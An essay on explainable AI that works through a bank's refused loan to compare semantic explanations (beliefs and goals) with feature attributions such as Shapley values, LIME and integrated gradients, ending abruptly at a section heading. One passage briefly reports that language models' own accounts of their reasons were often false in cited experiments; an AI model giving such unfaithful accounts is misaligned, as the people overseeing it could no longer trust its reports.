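# Semantic and quantitative explanations of AI decisions

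## What does it mean to ask why an AI system made a decision?

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that aims to help people understand why an AI system produced a particular output. The need for this is clearest when the output is a decision about a person. For example, banks use statistical models to estimate how likely an applicant is to fall behind on a loan, and they use that estimate to approve, price or refuse loans. Suppose a self-employed decorator applies for a loan to replace her van. The bank's model uses her income, existing debts, record of missed payments and a few other facts to calculate a risk score. The score is above the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan, and she asks why.

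The bank could answer with numbers, giving how much her debts raised the score and how much her income lowered it. That would be a quantitative explanation. An engineer could instead trace the computation inside the model to find which internal parts responded to which facts and how they combined into a score. This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability. Or the bank could say that the system refused the loan because it was aiming to avoid loans that borrowers don't repay, and it took her income to be unsteady because her two biggest contracts end in the spring. An account like that, in terms of what the system took to be true and what it was aiming at, is a semantic explanation, which the next section defines.

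The numbers, the trace and the reasons could all be correct for the same refusal, and having one of them does not give you the others. A true answer can also be unhelpful. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank telling a loan applicant that the algorithm had output a "no". They write that this may be a reason why the applicant has no loan, but it explains the refusal about as well as "because I said so" explains to a child why they can't have a second piece of candy. On their account, an answer explains only if it bears on the purpose of the question, leaves the hearer better able to act, and is at least roughly true.

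### Some vocabulary

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The bank's developers start with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights, and run it on records of past loans. When the output differs from what happened, a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. A feature is a measurable property that the model receives as input, such as income. Researchers who study the inside of models also use "feature" for an internal pattern that corresponds to a concept, but here it means an input unless it is called an "internal feature". "Influence" is a safer word than "weight" for how much a fact counted in one decision, because a model's weights are something different.

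Many learned models are neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple calculations. The intermediate numbers a network computes for a particular input are called its activations. Training sets the network's weights, which stay the same from one applicant to the next, while the activations change with each application.

A language model is a neural network trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, including about its own decisions. An AI agent is a language model that has tools, such as database access or an email account, and chooses one action after another to pursue a goal. An agent at the bank might fetch the decorator's credit file, read six months of her statements, write a note for the file and send the refusal.

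MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that contributed to a particular diagnosis. A learned model has no hand-written rules to list. What it learned is spread across its weights, and a large model has billions of them.

### What people want when they ask why

Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people explain things to each other. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from that work because he thought most explainable AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He drew four findings from the survey.

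Explanations are contrastive, because someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else. Miller calls this alternative the foil, and people often leave it unsaid. The decorator might mean "why refuse me rather than offer a smaller sum?", "why me, when you lent to my brother?" or "why now, when you approved me two years ago?", and these questions need different answers. If her brother has the same debts as she does, then her debts don't explain why he got a loan and she didn't, however much they raised her score. Miller takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton the condition that a contrastive answer has to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. This makes the explainer's job easier, since causes common to both cases can be left out, but only if the explainer knows which alternative the asker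 has in mind. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, hold that some why-questions have no foil and ask only about the plain fact. These call for an unbroken causal chain, which somebody reconstructing an accident may want.

Explanations are also selective. Miller mentions a story of a fatal car crash that is a few paragraphs long but has a causal chain of more than 20 events and 30 causes. People asked to explain such an event tend to pick one or two abnormal causes. The Challenger shuttle's explosion required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals seem a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch.

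Explanations are also social, in that people fit them to what they think the listener already knows. This is partly why people don't mention oxygen when they explain a fire.

The remaining finding is that probabilities satisfy people less than causes do. Miller's example is a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam. Hearing that most students got about 50% will not satisfy her. Hearing why most students did would be better, and hearing what was wrong with her own paper would be better still. Miller's claim is that a statistical pattern makes a poor explanation unless its cause comes with it, not that likelihood is unimportant. This is awkward for AI because a learned model is built out of statistical patterns. "Applicants with figures like yours have often defaulted" may fairly describe what produced the decorator's score, but she will still find it unsatisfying.

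Miller uses an example from Josephson and Josephson that illustrates the problem here. The fact that all the balls in a bag are red explains why you drew a red ball, but not why that ball is red. It is red because somebody painted it. Similarly, the pattern in past loans can explain why the model gave the decorator a high score, but not why she in particular would fail to repay, which is probably what she thought she was asking about.

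These findings concern what people ask for and accept, and most of the experiments behind them involve people explaining ordinary events or each other's behaviour. They are good evidence about how to present an explanation, but no evidence that an explanation people like is true. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants explaining a patient's symptoms preferred a single disease to a combination of diseases. This preference weakened but persisted when she gave them figures that made the combination more likely. Miller observes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better if the aim is to win someone's trust. Such an explanation could mislead someone whose task is to check the system.

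### Causes, reasons and justifications

"Why" can also mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller cites from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to roll. The psychologist Bertram Malle has pointed out that people mark the difference in ordinary speech. We ask for someone's reasons for choosing a book, but nobody has "reasons" for falling over. A cause is anything that helped bring the outcome about. A reason, when people talk about each other, is something the person believed or wanted and acted on. A major question in semantic explanation is whether a model's refusal is more like the roundness of a planet or that of a ball bearing.

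A justification shows that a decision was a good one but, unlike a cause or a reason, it need not have played any part in making the decision. Suppose the software that reads the bank's application forms dropped a digit from the decorator's income. That error is a cause of the refusal. The system's reason, if it had one, was that her income was far too low for the loan. Suppose also that her debts exceed a limit in the bank's lending policy, so a careful human lender would have refused her too. The bank writes to her about her debts. Everything in the letter is true and the refusal is defensible, but her debts did not lead to it. She spends a year paying them off, applies again, and is refused again because nobody has fixed the form reader.

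The international standards bodies ISO and IEC make this distinction in the March 2025 draft of a technical specification on explainability (ISO/IEC 2025). They define a rationale as the information on which a decision was based, and a justification as information that would be sufficient for choosing it, whether or not that information actually affected the process. They define an explanation as either of these, put in a form that humans can understand. The bank's letter is an explanation by that definition. Besold and Uckelman are stricter. They note that people are good at constructing rationalisations of their decisions after the fact, and that we don't generally accept these as adequate explanations. The stricter usage is more useful to anyone who has to act on the answer. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision, and a rationalisation if it makes the decision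 look sensible without doing so.

### One run, or the training behind it

People often ask why a decision process developed as it did, which can mean two things. They may want to know the course of one decision, meaning what the system looked at, what it concluded and what it did next. A run-level explanation describes this. Or they may want to know how the system came to decide this way at all, which calls for a training-history explanation about data, training and design choices.

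In an invented dialogue by Miller, a person asks an image classifier why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, and the answer is that the animal has eight legs. The person then asks how the system knows that spiders have eight legs, and the answer is that almost every eight-legged animal in its training data was labelled "spider". Miller points out that the second question is about the learning rather than the classification, and that a system would need a separate record of its learning to answer it.

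For the decorator, a run-level explanation might be that the system read her contracts, found their end dates and treated her income as unsteady. A training-history explanation might be that the bank's old records contained few self-employed borrowers, many of whom had defaulted in a recession. We can't learn about the recession from a log of the run, or about how the system interpreted her contracts from the old records. Some runs also involve much more to explain than others. A simple scoring model does one pass of arithmetic, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps, any of which could have gone wrong. Malle calls the human counterpart of training history the causal history of reasons, meaning things like culture or personality that shape a person's reasons without being among them.

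### Who is asking

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. A loan application is one of their worked cases. They separate the counter staff who use the system from the senior staff who set the lending policy, the applicant, and the regulators and ombudsmen who may examine the decision afterwards. A slightly different division is more convenient here:

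- The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and can override or stop it. At the bank, the operator's question is "should I let this refusal stand?"
- An auditor checks the system against a standard, usually from outside the team that built it, and might ask "would it have refused her if she had lived in a different postcode?"
- An overseer is a board, regulator or court with authority over whether and how the system may be used. Its question is "should the bank be using this for lending at all?"
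- The affected person is the decorator herself. "What would have to change for me to get the loan?"

No single document is likely to answer all of these, and the people asking want different things. Tomsett and colleagues note that an applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system too well could game it. The labels are also only a rough guide to what someone needs, since the decorator, for example, might have spent ten years as a credit analyst. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for conflating a person's expertise with what they need from the system.

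### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

The literature uses "explainability" and "interpretability" in conflicting ways. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 researchers and practitioners who work on explaining language software. Seven treated the words as interchangeable. Ten tied explainability to a model's outputs, regardless of what happens inside it, and ten tied interpretability to the model's inner workings. *AI RMF 1.0*, a risk-management framework published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), nearly reverses these meanings. There, explainability concerns a system's mechanisms and how it reached a decision, while interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. Miller equates the two terms. ISO/IEC (2025), in the published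 version of their specification, acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and use "explainability" as the umbrella term. In October 2026, *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) still found that some authors separate the terms and others don't.

The trouble goes deeper than two words. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that there is no consensus on what counts as an explanation in the first place. They had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and only 11% of the papers formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. (The figure is approximate: on a sample of 25 answers that the researchers checked by hand, they agreed with the language model 88% of the time.)

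From here on, "explanation" means any answer to the question of why a system made a decision, whether or not the answer is faithful. It can consist of numbers, a trace of the computation, or reasons. "Explainability" refers only to the field, and "interpretability" appears only in "mechanistic interpretability", except where a law or a named work uses either word in its own sense.

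## What makes an explanation semantic?

"Semantic" means "to do with meaning", and researchers apply the word to explanations in different ways. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) uses it for almost anything that makes a model easier for people to understand. The survey includes, for example, attempts to make each number in a model's representation of a word stand for something a person can name, such as parts of a house. A more demanding idea comes from a puzzle that Browne and Swift found in one popular kind of explanation and described in *Semantics and explanation* (2020).

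### One calculation, two very different results

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a decision to go the other way. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2018 as an explanation a bank could give to people who know nothing about its model. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000.

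A computer can find such explanations automatically. Let x be the application, written as a list of numbers, and let f be the model, so that f(x) = y is its decision. Choose the decision the applicant wanted, y′, and look for the changed application x′ that gets this decision while differing from x as little as possible:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y

Here d is some measure of the distance between two applications. To see why the choice of d matters, suppose the bank's model is simple. It starts at 100 points, subtracts one point for every £1,000 of income, adds two for every £1,000 of debt, and refuses anyone who scores above 75. The decorator earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, so she scores 90 and needs to lose 15 points. She could do that by earning more, owing less, or both.

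Wachter and her colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £4,000, changing income alone gives the smallest total, and the search returns an income of £45,000. With ordinary straight-line distance on the same scale, it would return about £9,100 more income and £2,900 less debt. Both answers are true of the model, but the single change is easier to understand.

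Now let x be a photograph of a building, f an image classifier and y′ the label "car". The same search finds an x′ that the classifier labels "car", often with high confidence, although people can't tell the two pictures apart. Researchers have studied such images, called adversarial examples, since 2014 as a weakness in neural networks. Browne and Swift ask how the same calculation can explain the loan decision but make the image decision look baffling.

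Wachter and her colleagues knew about the resemblance and thought they could account for it. They argued that adversarial methods use the wrong measure of distance, one that makes tiny changes to many pixels, while a good explanation would change only a few features. Browne and Swift reply with experiments in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network give at least one wrong label. People can see the changed pixel, but it still explains nothing. Wachter and her colleagues also objected that the real world wouldn't produce adversarial images. But these images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera, and someone could plant them on purpose.

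According to Browne and Swift, the difference is in what the numbers stand for. The decorator knows her income, can dispute the figure and might be able to change it, and she can see why a lender would care about it. None of this applies to the redness of one pixel. The things a person would point to in a picture of a building, such as its windows, take up different pixels in every photograph, so no search through pixel values will find them. A list of pixel values and a list of financial facts are the same kind of mathematical object, so a better search can't supply the missing meaning.

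They conclude that an explanation needs either inputs that already mean something to people or internal states whose meaning somebody has discovered. They illustrate the second option with an invented explanation in which a network labelled a picture "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32. At 0.87, the label would have been "car". They use a weak notion of meaning, in which a neuron means "hubcaps" to the extent that its activation reliably correlates with the presence of what English speakers call hubcaps.

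Not everyone accepts that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they differ formally in how they relate to the true label and in how far they can be from the original input. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, describes the optimisation problems as similar but the aims as different, since an attacker usually wants a change nobody will notice and an applicant wants a short list of changes she could make. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derived conditions under which popular methods for the two are equivalent, and upper limits on how much their results can differ.

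I don't think much hangs on this disagreement for the question of meaning.

Freiesleben's criterion also depends on what the input represents, because whether the altered picture still shows a building is a fact about the world that neither f nor d contains. The criterion is also hard to apply to loans. Browne and Swift point out that a refusal can't be checked against an independent truth, because the decision itself determines the outcome.

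The £45,000 answer is also incomplete, because it shows the decorator that a higher income would have changed the result, but not what the system inferred from her income.

### Meaning for the listener

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for NIST, uses fuzzy-trace theory to describe what information means to the listener. According to this psychological theory, people take in information at several levels of detail at once. They form a verbatim representation of the exact details, such as the chance of rain in each hour, and a gist of what those details amount to, such as "basically no chance of rain". People tend to decide using the least precise version that still makes a distinction they care about, so someone deciding whether to go to the beach will probably use the gist.

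Broniatowski's simplest example is a car's check-engine light. An account of the mechanism might be that the software detected irregular fuel flow, while the gist for the driver is that the car needs a mechanic. He uses "explanation" only for the account of the mechanism, which he judges against the system's implementation. He calls the gist an "interpretation" and judges it against the system's purpose.

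The driver can use this gist, but it doesn't explain why the light came on. This matters more in Broniatowski's medical example, where a model combines a patient's symptoms, puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 5–10% and recommends against antibiotics. His interpretation for the doctor is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, might have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. These are good reasons not to prescribe them, but the model's inputs were symptoms such as fever and a sore throat, and its calculation did not include side effects or resistance (although whoever chose the cut-off may have considered them). Much of the interpretation therefore justifies the recommendation rather than explaining why the model made it.

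Bollaert and Coppin (2024), in *Vers l'XAI sémantique* ("Towards semantic explainable AI", or XAI), also put the listener first. They describe an early wave of methods that mainly served engineers, and another from about 2018 that borrowed ideas about causes and contrasts from the social sciences. They want a third wave, "semantic explainability", which would start from whether users can grasp an explanation's meaning.

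In their fictional example, a system that monitors shipping warns that a fishing boat and a yacht may be smuggling migrants. A standard method might report that the fishing boat's switched-off transponder contributed to the alert. That isn't very informative, because crews often switch off their transponders to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. A semantic explanation would show the operator why this case is suspicious by adding that the boat switched its transponder off away from any known fishing ground, apparently on a course that avoided coastal radar.

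To produce explanations like this, Bollaert and Coppin propose that experts choose a set of "semantic features" in advance, such as "transponder off outside a fishing area". Neural networks would extract these features from the radar images and photographs, and a final module would classify the ships from the features alone. Because the explanation would use the same features as the final module, it would be less likely to be unrelated to the calculation. They present this as a first sketch, and the step from radar image to feature remains as opaque as before.

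Bollaert and Coppin hold that current AI systems cannot understand concepts, so people have to build meaning in. Browne and Swift, however, leave open the possibility that a network has learned meaningful states that researchers could find. Bollaert and Coppin also assume that the operator wants to know why the ships are suspicious, not how the system came to flag them. These questions can have different answers, so an operator might learn something true about smuggling and still not know what set off the alert.

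### Why a list of concepts is not enough

Since Browne and Swift wrote, researchers have found many recognisable concepts inside large language models, including an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that even a correct list of active concepts would leave out most of what we want to know. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

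We need to know both the proposition, a complete thought that can be true or false, and the system's stance towards it. Philosophers call this stance a propositional attitude. I can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, think there is a 25% chance of rain, or suppose that it will rain to work out what would follow. In Chalmers's lending example, a system that believes members of some group are often denied loans is very different from one that has this as a goal.

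The difference between believing and supposing could also matter to the decorator. Like a cautious human lender, the bank's AI agent might consider how she would manage if both her big contracts fell through. An engineer who examined the system's internal states at that moment might find the concepts "contracts" and "lost", and even evidence that they were joined in a single proposition. If the bank then told her that the system thought she had lost her contracts, she would send proof that she still had them. The proof would make no difference, because the system never believed they were lost.

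Chalmers doesn't think explanations in terms of attitudes should replace other kinds. He accepts that an account of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better. But such an account may be too complicated for people to follow, and he argues that it wouldn't explain why the system acted as it did. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes, though he says there are no broad and reliable methods for this yet.

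### Explaining a system as we explain a person

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli thinks that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are often all we need to judge an automated decision. He takes the phrase "semantic explanation" from David Leslie, who contrasts it with formal explanation. In the formal sense, a neural network is a "mathematical glass box" because we can inspect every calculation in it, but doing so doesn't tell us how the system reasoned its way to a conclusion.

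Zerilli builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we ignore the physics and rely on what each part is for, as when we consult a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. We could in principle predict its next move from the electrons in its circuits, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules.

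Zerilli's case rests partly on treating humans and machines alike. When a council bans tall buildings, we expect it to say that it believes the ban is necessary to protect the area's recreational facilities. We don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. If a machine takes over a job like this and is about as inscrutable as a brain, he sees no general reason to demand a deeper kind of explanation from it.

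He also argues that these explanations have two virtues that are often sufficient together. They are short enough to understand, and they let us predict what the system will do with other inputs, so we can check them. His example is a well-known experiment in which a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. The explanation "It took snow as a sign of a wolf, and there was snow in this picture" is enough to show that the classification was badly founded. It also lets us predict that the classifier will call a husky in the snow a wolf, and we can test that prediction.

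Zerilli thinks such an explanation can be highly idealised. It doesn't have to match the system's inner workings as long as it tracks the behaviour. This is the weakest part of his view. He considers a tool that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, which both correlate with race, but doesn't use race itself. An explanation citing race might predict the tool's scores well. Zerilli grants that it would be somewhat misleading but thinks it would still be valuable because it would reflect a real correlation. It would certainly alert an auditor to a problem. But an auditor who believed it and ordered the developers to remove race from the inputs would achieve nothing, because race was never an input.

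Zerilli accepts that some cases call for more depth, such as malfunctions, explanations that don't predict reliably, and correlations that nobody can interpret. Researchers once found that having asthma was correlated with recovering from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. The explanation "The system took asthma as a good sign" could be short, true and predictive, but a doctor who didn't know about the treatment still wouldn't know how to interpret it.

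### A working definition

From here on, a semantic explanation is an account of a decision in terms of what the system took to be the case, what it was aiming at and why that led to this outcome, in concepts the listener has. This usage is closest to that of Chalmers and Zerilli, but stricter than Zerilli's about matching the process. An explanation has to pass four tests:

1. It uses concepts the listener has. "Your contracts end in April" passes for the decorator, and "neuron 41435 was at 0.32" doesn't.
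2. It makes clear what role each content played, for instance whether the system believed that her income would fall, supposed it, or was trying to bring it about.
3. It answers the contrastive question that the listener is asking.
4. It is true to the process, or in other words faithful.

Suppose the decorator asks why the bank refused her now when it approved her two years ago, and the bank replies, "The system was trying to avoid loans that people are unlikely to repay. It saw that your two biggest contracts end in April and took this as a sign that your income would fall. Two years ago, your contracts had over a year left to run." She can understand every word, and the reply distinguishes the system's goal from its belief and names something that changed between the two applications.

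The bank can test whether the reply is also true to the process by running the application again with later end dates and everything else the same. If the system still refuses her, the end dates did not make the difference. If it approves her, that is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the dates could have affected the decision in another way. For example, the system might treat any contract that ends within six months as an incomplete document. The bank would need to look at the record of the run, or inside the model, to rule that out.

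Suppose the contracts did lead to the refusal, but the bank sends a different letter: "The system was trying to avoid lending to people who already owe too much. It took your debts to be above our limit. Two years ago, they were below it." This letter is just as clear, separates the goal from the belief, and answers her question. But the system would have refused her even if she had owed nothing, so the letter is a rationalisation. She can apply the first three tests herself by reading the letter, but somebody needs access to the system to apply the fourth.

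The £45,000 answer does fairly well by comparison. It uses familiar concepts, contrasts two outcomes and is true of the model. It fails only because it leaves out the role that any factor played in the decision. Many useful explanations will be incomplete in this way.

The tests can also conflict. Bollaert and Coppin describe a photograph of a cat that researchers altered until a classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence, although it looked unchanged to people. There is probably no everyday word for what the classifier was responding to, which Bollaert and Coppin call the problem of "alien thought". In such a case, an explanation in familiar concepts can only be approximate, and whoever gives it should admit that.

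### Do AI systems have beliefs and goals?

One objection is that AI systems don't believe or want anything. Some philosophers think that beliefs require consciousness, understanding, or a mind, and that AI systems have none of these. If they are right, every semantic explanation of an AI decision is false, including the explanation that the system took the decorator's income to be unsteady.

Chalmers replies that we can define generalised propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, and we can say so without claiming that it has experiences. The explanation depends on the part these states play in producing behaviour. Zerilli similarly thinks we can use the word "belief" by analogy if something plays the role in explaining a machine's behaviour that a belief plays in explaining a person's.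 He doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs, but he doesn't regard the word as a mere metaphor either.

This answers the objection, but if a thermostat qualifies, almost anything does, and "the system was aiming to" may add very little to an explanation. Zerilli faces this problem with a neural network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" can be rich, since they include all the generalisations it learned in training, such as that older prisoners with serious offences are high-risk. But its goal is just to assign risk scores, which comes close to saying that its goal is to do what it does. Zerilli concedes that the desires of such systems are somewhat trivial.

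For a simple scoring model, nearly all the information in a semantic explanation is in the beliefs. An agent's goals are more informative. An agent that handles loan applications might be trying to follow the lending policy, or to clear the queue before the end of the day. The two goals would lead it to act differently when a bank statement is missing, and an operator would want to know which one it was pursuing.

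Zerilli also assumes that the systems he discusses have no ulterior motives, so we can take their "reasons" in good faith. This assumption is reasonable for a network that only outputs a risk score, but much less safe for a language model that writes its own account of its reasons, because such accounts were often false in experiments Chalmers cites.

Dennett and Chalmers would also settle disputes about a system's beliefs differently. For Dennett, a system has a belief if attributing that belief helps us predict what the system does. Chalmers thinks evidence about internal mechanisms can count too. This matters when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as with race and its proxies, because then we can only find out which is true by examining the mechanism.

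### Meaning that lies outside the system

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) raise a different difficulty with the example of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what the number means, what makes it mean that, and which considerations led to it. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch the calculation, but she understands the score no better than before.

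Cappelen and Dever think that the bank is looking in the wrong place. You could study a dollar bill's threads and molecules without ever finding out what makes it valuable, because its value depends on how people use it. They hold that meaning is similar. This view is called externalism, and they take one version of it from the philosopher Saul Kripke. He argued that we use the name "Napoleon" to refer to a particular man because our use of it descends through a chain of speakers from an occasion when somebody gave him that name, whether or not we could describe him correctly.

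SmartCredit never had a naming ceremony, so Cappelen and Dever suggest that its training plays the same part. The programmers trained the network on millions of old cases that human credit assessors had scored, and this ties its outputs to the property of being high-risk.

Two banks could end up with models that have exactly the same weights, even though one trained its model on whether borrowers repaid their loans and the other on whether its loan officers had approved them. Both models would give the decorator 90 points. On an externalist view, the first score might mean that she is likely to default and the second that a loan officer would probably have turned her down. Nobody could discover this difference from the weights and activations, which are the same in both models.

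Chalmers has two main replies to externalism. We can include facts about a system's surroundings in the evidence we use to interpret it, or we can settle for "narrow content", the part of a state's meaning that depends only on what is inside the system. For example, we could say a system represents "the clear liquid around here" without deciding whether that liquid is water. The bank can likewise keep records of its training data and, where those are missing, describe the score more cautiously, as "similar to past applicants in the group labelled high-risk". Externalism therefore adds to the evidence a semantic explanation needs, but doesn't make one impossible.

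Cappelen and Dever want explanations that give reasons. They write that "without content, there are no reasons", and they see their theory of what SmartCredit's outputs mean as a first step. They admit that the theory doesn't yet tell Lucie why she is high-risk. But they argue that people explained their actions long before anyone knew about neurons, and they conclude that trying to explain AI by studying a network's computational structure is a mistake.

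That conclusion goes too far. A system's history may determine what "unsteady income" means in the system, but whether unsteady income or debt led to this particular refusal depends on what happened in the run. People do explain themselves without studying their brains, but they also rationalise, and we often can't tell when they do.

Cappelen and Dever's stop-sign detector example gives another reason to look inside a model. A few bits of coloured tape on a stop sign can make such a detector miss it, even though no driver would be fooled. They infer that the detector may be tracking some complicated property of images that happened to coincide with stop signs in the training pictures. A credit model could have the same fault. Its training records might show that the bank meant it to detect people who won't repay, while the model actually responds to something that went along with not repaying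 in the old data but no longer does.

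## What do feature attributions explain?

To find out what a credit model responds to, people usually start with a feature attribution method, which assigns each input feature a numerical share of one of the model's outputs. The decorator's bank might report that her missed payments lowered her score by 0.20 and her income lowered it by 0.15. Both figures come from an exact calculation, but people can easily infer more from them than the calculation supports.

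### Sharing out a score

The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way for players to divide money they win together, based on what each smaller group would have won on its own. In explainable AI, the features are the players, and the money is the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output.

Let N be the set of n features, and let v(S) be the model's average output when we know only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

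φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when we learn i on top of S. The first is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i makes if we learn the features one at a time in a random order.

Suppose the bank has replaced its points formula with a learned model that uses only income and missed payments. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and this time a higher score is better.

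| What we know about the decorator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.40 |
| Missed payments | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.15 |

If we learn her income first, the score falls by 0.10, from 0.50 to 0.40. If we learn it second, the score falls by 0.20, from 0.35 to 0.15. Income therefore gets the average, −0.15. Missed payments lower the score by 0.15 if they come first and by 0.25 if they come second, so they get −0.20. The two values add up to −0.35, the total change from 0.50 to 0.15.

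Together, the two facts lower her score by 0.35, which is 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects (0.10 + 0.15). The Shapley value assigns half of this extra 0.10 to each feature, and nobody could detect the interaction from the final numbers.

Shapley proved that his is the only division that obeys four rules:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get the same share.
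- Dummy: a feature that never makes any difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

These rules are sensible for dividing money, but it is less obvious that an explanation of a refusal should obey them. The efficiency rule in particular causes problems, which are discussed below.

The exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features. Two features have four sets, but twenty have over a million, so SHAP, the software most people use, often estimates the values from a sample.

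### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, from 2016, takes a model, one example and a way of making slightly altered copies of that example. It runs the copies through the model, fits a linear formula to the results and returns the formula's slopes.

Integrated gradients, from 2017, takes a neural network, an example and a baseline input, such as an all-black picture. It measures how sensitive the output is to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the example. For each feature, it returns the average sensitivity multiplied by the feature's change from baseline to example. Like Shapley values, the results add up to the difference between two outputs, in this case the network's outputs for the example and the baseline.

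These methods can describe the same decision very differently. The bank's old points formula subtracted one point for every £1,000 of income and added two for every £1,000 of debt. For the decorator, who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, LIME would return the formula's slopes, −1 for income and +2 for debt. Integrated gradients, with a baseline applicant who earns £40,000 and owes £5,000, would return +10 for each. The two methods give income opposite signs, and both are right, because earning more would lower her risk score and earning less than the baseline applicant has raised it.

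### Compared with whom?

If the baseline is instead another decorator, whom the bank approved, with an income of £30,000 and debts of £2,000, integrated gradients returns 0 for income and +16 for debt. The applicant's income is no longer a reason for the decision, even though she and the model are the same. The baseline is in effect Miller's foil, the unstated alternative in a why-question. A bank that reports attributions without their baseline therefore doesn't specify which question it is answering.

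Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show how much this choice can matter with real applicants. They trained a model on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated a bank that refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 23%. To see what a fact contributed, they replaced it with the average for all borrowers. On that basis, the size of the loan looked like the main reason for four refusals. One applicant had asked for $16,122 more than average. They then replaced each fact with the value they would expect from approved applicants who were otherwise similar. The same request was now only $123 too high, while the applicant's income was $32,568 too low, and income became the main reason. (They showed the shift with counterfactual explanations and didn't recompute the SHAP values, but SHAP fills in missing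 facts in the same way.)

We also have to choose what it means not to know a feature. One option is to fill the gap with values from randomly chosen applicants, but this can produce impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The other is to use only applicants who match on the known features. This keeps the people realistic, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses, because that feature is correlated with one it does use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two options agree only when the features are independent, which is rarely true of facts about people's finances. Their survey concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and ends with a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report alongside the attributions.

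A feature's attribution can depend on how the feature is represented. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) examined a model's prediction for one person in US census data. Age was the most important feature according to SHAP. When they grouped ages into 12 equal ranges and changed nothing else about the model or SHAP, age dropped to fifth. A company that wanted to hide its use of age could search for a grouping that has this effect.

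None of these numbers shows what would happen if the decorator really earned more. The first way of filling gaps is causal in a narrow sense, because it changes the program's inputs and records the outputs. But a real rise in income might come from a salaried job, which would also change her hours, her contracts and perhaps her debts. According to Sarpong and Commey, attributions become causal claims about the world only under assumptions that people rarely state. Karimi (2026) goes further in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, arguing that every question in explainable AI is causal and can't be answered properly without a causal model of the system. Building such a model of the bank's software is demanding but possible, since an engineer can change any input and run the program again, but nobody can rerun a borrower's life with a different income.

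### Same outputs, same attributions

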